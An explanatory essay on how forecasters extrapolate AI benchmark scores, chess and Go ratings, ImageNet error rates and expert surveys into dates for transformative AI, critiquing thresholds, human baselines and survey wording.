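# How benchmark trends were turned into forecasts of transformative AI

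## How a test score becomes a forecast date

Forecasting from benchmarks means extending the trend in AI test scores to estimate when AI will reach some level of ability or have some effect on the world. Researchers give successive AI systems the same test, plot the scores, and continue the curve until it reaches a level they consider significant. The forecast is the year in which the curve reaches that level. People have applied the method to board games, image recognition, language exams and programming, and the resulting dates now affect national policy, investment and safety research.

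A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One of the best known, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a system's score is the percentage it answers correctly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of forecasting methods for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020 and that several leading models had passed 86% by 2024. The test's human baseline, meaning the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks, is the roughly 90% that human experts score. A baseline set by ordinary members of the public would be much lower.

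By 2024 MMLU was also close to saturation, meaning that the best systems scored so near the maximum that the test could barely distinguish them. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A forecaster then has to switch to a harder test, and the new curve does not continue the old one.

MMLU is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something people cannot measure directly. People care about a model's score on the law questions mainly because it might track how well the model would handle legal work. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it, and proxies share this weakness. A company that trains its model with the exam in mind can raise the score more than the underlying ability, and the same thing happens by accident when exam questions turn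 up in the training data.

### What the dates refer to

Forecasters attach their dates to several different events, and three names for those events recur.

The broadest term is transformative AI, which Karnofsky (2016) introduced for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It roughly meant AI that causes a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition that an AI system can meet in any of several ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or most wages in 2016. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as with very advanced surveillance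 or autonomous weapons.

The definition depends on a system's effects, so one with large gaps in its abilities can still qualify. Karnofsky's example is an AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up research dramatically, whatever its other limitations. Readers have found this hard to remember, and Muehlhauser concedes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it.

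The large surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Some older work uses the same term for a much lower bar, machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, so it is easy to compare dates without noticing that the definitions differ.

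Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most loosely defined of the three terms. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use. One includes HLMI as a kind of AGI, and another includes transformative AI. AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra grants in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the term is vague, and tries to avoid it. Cotra prefers to forecast a "self-sufficient" AI population, one that could maintain its own chips, power plants and robots, and keep multiplying, if every human died.

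Some forecasters don't define what they are predicting. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without saying what would count. An expert panel in the same year gave a median of 2050, using a definition that required AI to be better than the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Without a definition for the 2027 prediction, nobody can tell how far the two forecasts disagree.

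### One group of forecasters, several dates

A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how much a forecast date depends on the wording of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's recruits included 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. According to Hadshar, one question asked when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions competently across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median answer was 2060.

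The superforecasters also gave a median probability of about 3% that world output in at least one year before 2100 would exceed the previous record by more than 15%. The Institute used that threshold as its definition of transformative AI in a follow-up questionnaire. In the same follow-up, the superforecasters put only a 13% chance on AI that could cheaply and fully substitute for human labor, or have comparably profound effects, by 2070. So the typical superforecaster expected AI to pass a demanding set of tests around 2060 but did not expect the economic transformation this century. These are group medians, and slightly different groups answered each question, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it.

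A forecast date also depends on which milestone is being forecast. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, based partly on the trend in how long a task AI can finish. His median estimate is that it will take another ten years before AI actually does half of that work. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu began an answer about dates for a "drop-in remote worker" by asking whether it had to do literally everything people can do remotely or just most of it. The largest gap among these examples is in survey results from Grace and colleagues: 2047 for the automation of every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation, though different respondents answered the two questions.

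Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. In *AI Timelines*, by Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, three experienced forecasters answered the same question about when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their median estimates were 4, 13 and 40 years away.

### Four steps from score to date

Forecasters who use benchmark trends all follow the same four steps. They start with test scores, fit a curve to the scores against either calendar time or the computing power that went into the systems, and mark a threshold on the curve. They then claim that a system that crosses the threshold is transformative AI or will soon bring it about.

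Forecasting from test scores assumes that a score means the same thing from one year to the next. If the questions have leaked into the training data, or if later systems had more attempts or better tools, part of the apparent trend comes from those changes.

Forecasters who extend a curve assume that whatever produced past progress will continue, and that they have picked the right shape. They cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau by extrapolation. A curve of test scores often looks tidier when plotted against computing power than against time, but getting a date from it requires a second forecast of how much computing power companies will be able to buy and when.

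Forecasters who set a threshold assume that a particular score is special. They usually pick the human baseline or a near-perfect score. The baseline depends on who took the test, and a perfect score may be out of reach if the answer key has mistakes.

The next claim, that crossing the threshold means transformative AI, usually gets the least argument of the four. Forecasts give data for the scores and error bars for the curves, but often only a sentence or two of intuition for the link to the real world. Sarma and colleagues call the relationship between benchmark scores and general intelligence "unclear". When a reader of the essay *Broad Timelines* asked for a more concrete milestone, its author replied that choosing one would not remove the problem. If the target is the year when AI could replace 99% of remote workers, one still has to forecast how that year relates to the things one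 cares about, such as the deadline for making AI safe.

### A worked example

Suppose the best AI system scores 20% on a new test, and a year later the best system scores 50%. When will AI master the test?

A straight line through the two points rises 30 percentage points a year. The first score is 80 points below 100%, so the line reaches 100% after 80/30, or about 2.7 years. But the line also gives impossible scores of 110% three years after the first score and minus 10% one year before it.

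A logistic curve avoids this. It is S-shaped, nearly flat close to 0%, steep in the middle and nearly flat again close to 100%. The easiest way to follow it is through odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. A score of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 50% means odds of 1 to 1, so the odds quadrupled in a year. The logistic curve assumes that they go on quadrupling:

score after t years = 1 / (1 + 4^(1 − t))

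The curve never reaches 100%, but it reaches 99% when the odds are 99 to 1. If the odds quadruple each year, this happens log 99 / log 4, or about 3.3, years after the second score, which is 4.3 years after the first.

| Years after the first score | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 110% (impossible) | 94% |
| 4 | 140% (impossible) | 98.5% |

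In the row for year two, both curves are at exactly 80%, so a third annual score right on trend would not help to choose between them. The curves separate only near the top, so scores could not distinguish them until shortly before the forecast date.

The effect of the curve's shape depends on the threshold. The line reaches 90%, a plausible human baseline, after 2.3 years and the logistic curve reaches it after 2.6, a difference of three months. At 99% the difference is about 20 months. Small errors in the scores also change the dates. If the second system had scored 45%, the line would reach 100% after 3.2 years and the logistic curve would reach 99% after 5.0.

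This arithmetic doesn't show what a system scoring 99% could do in the world. If the test were a bar exam, such a system might be able to run a law practice, or it might lose track of a client's instructions within a week, and either would be consistent with every number in the table. The choice of curve moved the date by less than two years, while the superforecasters of 2022 put at least four decades between AI passing tests and AI transforming the economy.

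### The four steps in a real forecast

In 2023, the research group Epoch AI built a model in which all four steps are explicit. Its score is cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. Its curve is a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as developers use larger models and more data. To turn computing power into years, Epoch AI projected spending on training, hardware prices and improvements in algorithms.

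Epoch AI based the threshold on an imagined human judge trying to tell a language model's writing from an expert's. The model is good enough when the judge would need to read something like a whole scientific paper to be sure which of them wrote it. Epoch AI took the length from an internal poll, which gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (word fragments). It used another poll to correct for how much slower human judges are than ideal ones, and calls this correction perhaps the most subjective parameter in its forecasting model.

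Epoch AI considered producing work indistinguishable from real scientific work a strong candidate for a task that would be transformative once AI mastered it, and added in a footnote that cheap automation of research would probably speed up economic growth. The document offers little more argument than this, though it devotes separate passages to chip lifetimes and to the share of world output that a training run could use. Epoch AI defined transformative AI as AI that would cause a change on the scale of the industrial revolution "if deployed widely", but its model has no component for deployment and counts transformative AI as achieved in the year when computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, passes the requirement.

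With default settings, the median was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI cautioned that these were the outputs of an extrapolation and not its considered view. The wide range is a strength, but it reflects uncertainty about the inputs and mostly leaves out doubt about whether AI whose writing could pass for a scientist's would transform anything.

### Other ways to get a date

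Sarma and colleagues compare trend extrapolation with three other families of method. Their report is not a systematic review, and language models drafted most of its text for the researchers to check and revise, but it is a useful overview. Expert surveys ask AI researchers for dates or probabilities. The respondents know the technology, but small changes in wording can change their answers a lot. Crowd platforms and prediction markets pool many forecasts and have done well on short-range questions. They also need conditions that someone can check, which narrows what is being forecast and probably makes the dates earlier. For instance, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that the platform Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions, a definition it criticizes, and that the median forecast there in February 2026 was 2033. Compute-centric models estimate how much computing power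 transformative AI would need, often by comparison with the human brain, and then when developers will have it. Epoch AI's model belongs partly to this family.

Extrapolation is attractive because it starts from things AI systems have actually done. Sarma and colleagues also take some comfort from seeing forecast dates move earlier under several independent methods. That independence is easy to overstate, because survey respondents and market traders look at the same benchmark charts as everyone else, and Alexander cites one of those charts by name.

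In 2016, Karnofsky looked for trends that might date transformative AI and found little he could use. The most relevant work was on when an affordable computer would match the processing power of a human brain. AI researchers had by then been scoring their systems at games and image recognition for years.

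## Game ratings and image-recognition error rates

Chess has the longest record of such scores. Players and programs have Elo ratings, which testers calculate from the results of games, and the gap between two ratings predicts how a match will go. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, then, counting a draw as half a win,

stronger player's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo system, two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 50 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 57%, 200 points to 76%, and 400 points to 91%. Elo has no maximum, so the best programs' ratings can keep rising long after they pass the world champion's. But a rating is only meaningful relative to the other players on the same list. In early 2012, all the top programs on one list lost about 200 points at once, probably because the people running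 it had changed their method.

### Fifty points and one stone a year

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) collected these rating lists for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, so a leading program would typically score about 95% against the best program from ten years earlier. Grace estimated from very noisy data that faster hardware accounted for roughly half of the gain.

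Progress in Go was harder to measure. Go players express strength in ranks, and each amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra piece that the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. Grace combined ratings from an online Go server, guesses by people in the field, and results from a prize contest in which programs played strong teenagers with shrinking handicaps. Programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades, but unevenly. In the contest, the record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and at another point it didn't change for three years.

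MIRI wanted evidence about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster. Grace suggested that the explosion might last about as long as existing algorithms take to double in quality, but did not try to date the arrival of general AI. Going from chess ratings to an intelligence explosion is a large step, and Grace gave reasons for caution. Qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than the ones people care about. The shape of a curve also depends on the unit. As a chess program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its Elo rating rises in a straight line. Nobody had good data on the effort put into the programs, so Grace assumed that it stayed roughly stable over a few years.

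### AlphaGo arrives early

In a table of game-playing programs in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that as of 2012 the Zen programs for Go had reached 6 dan, the level of a very strong amateur, and that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year. He adds that they might beat the world champion "in about a decade" if "this rate of improvement continues". That forecast pointed to somewhere between 2022 and 2024, depending on whether the decade is counted from the 2012 data or from the book's publication.

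AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). The date Bostrom predicted was at least five years too late.

Another extrapolation was much more accurate. Brundage (2016) reports in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that Hiroshi Yamashita extended the Go trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year off. Bostrom's forecast of a decade implies that the champion stood about ten amateur ranks above Zen, so Yamashita must have assumed a smaller gap or faster progress. Yamashita was also a little lucky, since progress slowed after 2011 and a new extrapolation in 2014 would probably have given a later date.

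Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, attributed AlphaGo's jump in strength mainly to the resources DeepMind had used. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written most earlier Go programs. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people and a large set of recorded games, and its biggest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. Brundage could find no earlier program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, though one from Facebook used 64 graphics chips. On its smallest reported hardware, AlphaGo would have rated only slightly above the best existing programs, and adding hardware alone took it from amateur to professional strength.

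AlphaGo's method was also new. It used neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to judge positions and suggest moves, and combined them with the search technique that older programs used. Brundage notes that other programs were improving quickly too. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7 dan range in January 2016, reportedly because it had started to use neural networks, so the trend was steepening even without AlphaGo.

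Brundage doubted that AlphaGo had departed from the trend once one adjusts for the extra people, data and hardware. Those extra resources are a reasonable explanation for the jump, but they would have been little help to a forecaster in 2014, who would have had to predict that a rich company was about to take up Go, ending the stable effort that Grace had assumed. Brundage's plot of AlphaGo's rating against its hardware was more useful. On the eve of the match with Lee, it suggested that longer thinking time might be enough to reach Lee's level, and Brundage gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning.

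### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

Brundage also forecast scores on a benchmark of several dozen Atari video games, which the 2016 survey of AI researchers covered too. Researchers train one learning program on each game separately, with the same settings throughout, and report its median or mean score across the games. Random play scores 0% and a professional game tester scores 100%.

In early 2016 Brundage drew a straight line and an exponential curve through past results and predicted a median of 190% to 250% by the end of the year. Two DeepMind papers reported medians near the two ends of that range. In January 2017 Brundage forecast again, with 80% confidence that the best median at the end of the year would be between 300% and 500%, 60% that it would be between 400% and 500%, and 60% that the mean would be between 1,500% and 4,000%.

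Brundage (2018) found in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* that all three forecasts had come true. A DeepMind system called Ape-X reached a median of 434%. Two other forecasts, each made with 70% confidence, failed. One was that AI would score above 120% on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game that requires long exploration before the player earns any points. A single run had passed that mark in 2016, but nobody could do it reliably. The other was that there would be an impressive result in transfer learning, which means using skills from one task on another. An expert Brundage consulted saw significant progress but no single achievement that most of the field would call really impressive.

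Brundage's overall Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, was 0.22. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. (The published sum includes a sub-forecast that Brundage had decided not to count. Without it, the score is 0.21.) The three Atari forecasts, which extrapolated trends, scored 0.12, while the other eight forecasts scored 0.25, the same as always saying 50%. Brundage likewise concluded that trends had been a better guide than a few optimistic experts or the popularity of a research area.

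Three forecasts are too few to show that, particularly when two of them concern the same number. Their score also depended on counting Ape-X, which used far more computing power than earlier systems. The best median Brundage knew of from a system with resources comparable to the earlier ones was 223%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped with the review, thought all three forecasts would have failed in a like-for-like comparison. Had Brundage scored them that way, their Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than guessing.

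Even taken at face value, the successes provide little information about the failures. A median score across some fifty games depends only on the games in the middle, so it can double while the hardest game stays unsolved. Many small improvements push it up, so it tends to move smoothly. *Montezuma's Revenge*, by contrast, required solving one particular problem, and transfer learning had no agreed score to extrapolate. Transfer learning was probably the item on Brundage's list that mattered most for general AI.

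### ImageNet and its human baseline

Image recognition had a similar record of steady improvement. The ImageNet contest, which started in 2010, gave every team about 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories and tested their systems on 100,000 new photographs. A system could make five guesses per picture, and its "top-5 error" was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. The figures to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organizers' account of the contest, and the later ones come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

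| Year | Winner's top-5 error |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.57% |
| 2017 | 2.25% |

The first two results would have been a poor basis for a forecast. A straight line through them reaches 5%, the usual estimate of human error, around 2020, and a logistic curve reaches it around 2026. Expert opinion was no more helpful. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who wrote in May 2012 that the best vision software tends to level off considerably below human ability. That autumn, a neural network now known as AlexNet cut the winning error rate by more than nine percentage points, roughly four years of progress at the earlier straight-line rate. Another entry from the same team, trained with extra data, had an error rate of 15.3%.

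The human error rate came from a small test with two expert annotators. Russakovsky and colleagues used experts because they found the task extremely hard for untrained people, who often didn't know that the right category existed. The annotators worked from a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and took about a minute per image. One practiced on 500 images, then labeled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong, which became the figure for "human-level performance". The other practiced on 100, labeled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

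Other human baselines were available. Five people without training tried the task for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and their median accuracy was 81%. Russakovsky and colleagues also estimated the two annotators' combined accuracy by counting an image as correct if either one got it right.

| Human baseline | Error | Winning entries did better from |
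|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people | 19% | 2012 |
| Annotator with 100 practice images | 12.0% | 2013 |
| Annotator with 500 practice images | 5.1% | 2015 |
| Either annotator correct, on 204 shared images | 2.4% | 2017 |

So the date when AI reached "human level" varies by up to five years, depending on which humans it is compared with. The people in the table saw different image sets, some of them small, so the comparison is rough.

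In February 2015 He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft announced an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. They believed this was the first published result better than the human figure. Their entry combined six models, and the best single model had an error of 5.71%. The margin over the annotator was 0.16 percentage points. The annotator's error was measured on only 1,500 images, so sampling error alone puts the true rate anywhere from about 4% to 6%, and the result was closer to a tie. By the end of the year the winning error was 3.57%, clearly better than the annotator's.

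The annotator and the Microsoft system also made different kinds of mistakes. About 37% of the annotator's errors came from fine distinctions, such as those among the contest's 120 or so breeds of dog. The Microsoft system was good at these, but it failed on 49% of images of letter openers and 38% of images of spotlights.

### What people inferred about general AI

Microsoft announced only that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" at classifying the objects defined in ImageNet. Others went further, including Veritone, a company that sells AI software. Its blog post *Stanford index AI image speech recognition equals betters human levels* described image and speech recognition as attaining "a technological singularity of their own". He and colleagues had already written that their result did not show even that machine vision was better than human vision at recognizing objects in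 general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday things that people find trivial.

The more serious arguments from game results were mostly about how suddenly general AI might arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go with very little innovation over earlier AI. On this view, a small technical advance could also produce a sudden jump in general ability. Scott Alexander, in *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse*, had once found it convincing that AI would pass quickly through the range of human ability, but was struck by Grace's finding that chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best.

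I don't think either case transfers well to general AI. ImageNet systems took three years to go from the untrained human baseline to the trained one, while the comparable progress in chess took decades, so there is no typical speed to apply.

Yudkowsky also thought AlphaGo was important evidence about when AI would surpass people. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AlphaGo* objected that this reasoning "proves too much", since one could have said the same when programs beat professionals at checkers or chess. Bostrom had made a similar point about chess. Experts in the late 1950s thought that a successful chess machine would get to the core of human intellect, but an algorithm that could only play chess turned out to be enough. Bostrom also wrote that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises".

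AlphaGo is harder to interpret than the old chess programs, because neural networks like the ones it used also worked on other problems. Brundage argued that researchers had found general methods for building narrow systems but had not yet built general systems. A single learning method could master dozens of Atari games, but it had to learn each one from scratch.

### After the tests saturated

The ImageNet contest retired its classification task after 2017. By then, some of the measured error came from faults in the answer key. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) describes an experiment in which crowd workers looked at images that a leading model had got wrong, alongside the model's five guesses. Counting a guess as correct if most of the workers accepted it cut the model's error rate from 6.44% to 1.94%. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), reviewers relabeled a set of 50,000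 images and discarded 3,163 that had no proposed label left after the review.

World economic growth stayed within its usual range throughout this period. Face recognition and other vision software found commercial uses, but success on the test only partly carried over to practical use. According to AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy an unseen challenge confounding todays AI* (2024), people still outperformed object-recognition models in real applications, partly because researchers had no measure of how difficult their test images were.

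The next big gains in generality came from language models, which can attempt many tasks without separate training for each. Neither Elo ratings nor ImageNet scores measured that ability. Bostrom had written in 2014 that a system that understood language as well as an adult would probably either already have general human-level intelligence or be a very short step away from it.

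## Expert surveys and their task milestones

Game ratings and ImageNet scores each covered a single skill, and nobody had a comparable score for human work as a whole. The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers directly when they expected AI to reach various milestones. Katja Grace, who had collected the chess and Go ratings, led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

The narrowest questions are about single tasks, such as folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee, or beating professional game testers at every Atari game. Respondents estimate when each task will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

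Other questions are about jobs. Respondents first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job likely to be among the last automated. After that, they give a date for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. A separate group answers the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which applies the same standard to every task instead of every occupation.

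The survey asks half the respondents how many years it will take for the chance of reaching a milestone to be 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probability wording). It asks the other half how likely the milestone is to be reached within 10 years, 20 years, and 40 or 50 years (the fixed-year wording). Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

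| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts gives each respondent a random selection of questions, so each date is based on answers from only some of them. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation, while each task got around 250 estimates. About 15% of the researchers contacted that year took part. AI Impacts had invited authors from six publication venues, up from two in 2022. Authors from the original two answered much like the rest, so the wider invitation probably does not explain the 13-year drop in the HLMI date.

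Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019, and 524 of the 2,652 people they invited took part. Their definition was looser, requiring machines to do almost all tasks, and the respondents' forecast was 2060.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

In all three surveys, respondents expected full automation to become feasible more than sixty years after HLMI. But occupations are made of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore become feasible no later than HLMI, or very soon after. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wondered whether respondents really expected AI to do everything better than people and then have little effect for several generations.

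Slow adoption should not explain the gap, because respondents were told to consider only feasibility when answering both questions. Readers of the survey often miss this instruction. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, describe the full-automation date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the full-automation question follows a series of questions about particular jobs. The second difference seems more likely to matter, because respondents who have just thought about automating surgery, and then about the hardest job to automate, have specific obstacles in mind that the phrase "every task" does not bring up.

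The median answers in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) fit that explanation. Under the fixed-probability wording, respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and of automated AI research within 50. Taken literally, these answers imply that machines would do every task better than people ten years before they could do AI research, even though AI research is one of those tasks.

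The choice between fixed probabilities and fixed years also has a large effect. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers from 2023 before any curve-fitting:

| Question in 2023 | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 | 30% |
| Full automation of labor | 70 | 2% |

Respondents asked for the year when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would become as likely as not typically put it 20 years away. Those asked instead for the probability of HLMI within 20 years typically said 30%, and their median did not reach 50% until 40 years out. When this second group was asked about full automation, their median was only 10% even at 50 years. HLMI and full automation are arguably the same event, yet the answers suggested a wait of 20 years or much more than 50, depending on which version of the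 questionnaire respondents received.

Wording can matter even more when the probabilities are small. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two ways of asking.

Adamczewski proposes pooling the answers for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation with equal weight, then taking the median across respondents. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling makes it harder for readers to pick whichever date they like. In a sample of 20 publications citing the 2023 survey, Adamczewski found seven that reported either date, and six of those reported only the earlier HLMI date.

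But pooling makes most sense if respondents have a settled belief that each question measures imperfectly. Adamczewski acknowledges that expert opinion on this subject may instead be "undefined or unstable". The respondents also disagree, with the middle half of them giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

### Fractional progress

AI Impacts also used a method that produces a date without asking for one. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed asking researchers how far their own subfield has come. Each respondent says how long they have worked in an area, and what fraction of the distance between its starting point and human-level performance it has covered in that time. If the area has covered a fraction f in T years, and continues at the same average rate,

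years remaining = T × (1 − f) / f

Suppose a researcher has worked on machine translation for 20 years and thinks the field has come 10% of the way in that time. At that rate, half a percentage point a year, the remaining 90% would take 180 years. The same calculation gives 60 years if a colleague with the same experience estimates 25%, and 20 years if the estimate is 50%.

Hanson found that this method gave much later dates than direct questions did. In 2023, however, its median projection was 19 years, shorter than the direct forecasts of 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for full automation.

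The method extrapolates in a straight line from a researcher's impression of progress instead of a test score, so it ignores changes in pace. In the 2023 survey, 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. If a field covered 10% of the distance in one decade and 30% in the next, the formula would give another 30 years for the remaining 60%. At the second decade's pace, the field would need 20 years, and if its pace kept tripling every decade, it would need about eight.

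Researchers also have no natural unit for "distance", and even a good measure can give unstable results. ImageNet contestants could have measured distance by how far the winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 toward the better annotator's 5.1%. By 2011 they had covered about 10% of that distance in one year, which implied they would match the annotator around 2020. By 2012 they had covered 51% in two years, which implied 2014. One more year of data moved the projected date six years earlier, and the new date was only about a year too early.

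Even a correct answer would cover only one subfield. HLMI requires human-level performance in every subfield, including the slowest, and in tasks that no subfield studies. The method therefore gives something closer to a date for the median research area than for general AI.

### Scoring the 2016 task forecasts

Some of the single-task forecasts are now old enough to check. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) reviewed the first survey's 32 tasks six and a half years later. Because "feasible" allows a lab up to a year to do the work, Levermore counted a task as feasible five and a half years after the survey if someone had publicly done it by early 2023.

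Levermore judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The survey's median probabilities implied that it would have reached about 9. Those probabilities had a Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for assigning 50% to every milestone.

Levermore also tested whether the researchers had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. Making every milestone arrive 1.5 times later or sooner worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27, so the overall pace they predicted was about right. Randomly swapping the dates among the tasks worsened it to 0.31. This suggests the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first, though Levermore tried only one shuffle. AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

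A forecaster who expected 9 of the 32 milestones to be met, but had no idea which ones, would have scored 0.22 by giving every task the same probability, about 28%. The researchers scored 0.19, so their knowledge of individual tasks improved their score by only about 0.03.

The result also depends on how the questions were worded. Levermore scored only the fixed-probability answers, because none of the fixed-year dates had arrived. In five of ten tasks Levermore sampled, the fixed-year group gave later forecasts than the fixed-probability group, and in two it gave earlier ones. For example, the fixed-probability group gave a 50% chance of writing a song that could reach the top forty within 10 years, while the fixed-year group gave a 27.5% chance over the same period.

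Progress on the game milestones was slow overall, but AI reached one well-known milestone years before the 2016 respondents had expected. In 2020, DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set.

Grace and colleagues kept all the original tasks in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, including the Atari one, whether or not they thought AI had already done them. This led to a complaint that the 2022 panel had put finished tasks years into the future, which suggests it did not know the field well. The complaint is fair, but the questionnaire contributed to the problem. Respondents had to say how many years remained, so anyone who thought a task was finished had to enter zero. The fixed-year group could not do even that. The most they could give was a 100% chance within ten years, and the fitted curve would then place the event somewhere in that decade.

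### From tasks to long-run dates

Levermore thought the score should move people slightly toward trusting the researchers' longer forecasts, but had found no evidence on whether accuracy over a few years carries over to decades. A more basic problem is that the same survey produced long-run dates of 2061 and 2136, and a good record on song-writing and laundry is no reason to prefer one over the other.

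Changes in the task forecasts also barely track changes in the long-run dates. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for the 32 tasks on both questionnaires moved earlier by an average of one year, though 11 of the tasks moved later. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full-automation date 48 years earlier. Some of this difference is expected, since a small change of pace has a bigger effect on a distant date. But most of the tasks were about ten years away or less, so one year is a change of roughly 10%, and the same percentage cut to the 38-year wait for HLMI would be about four years rather than 13.

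Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 14 years earlier, but the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared moved later. This is probably partly because the list still included tasks that AI had already completed. Still, respondents do not seem to base their HLMI dates on their task forecasts.

According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, respondents to a 2025 survey who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. Their accuracy that year therefore cannot show which group is right about the next twenty years.

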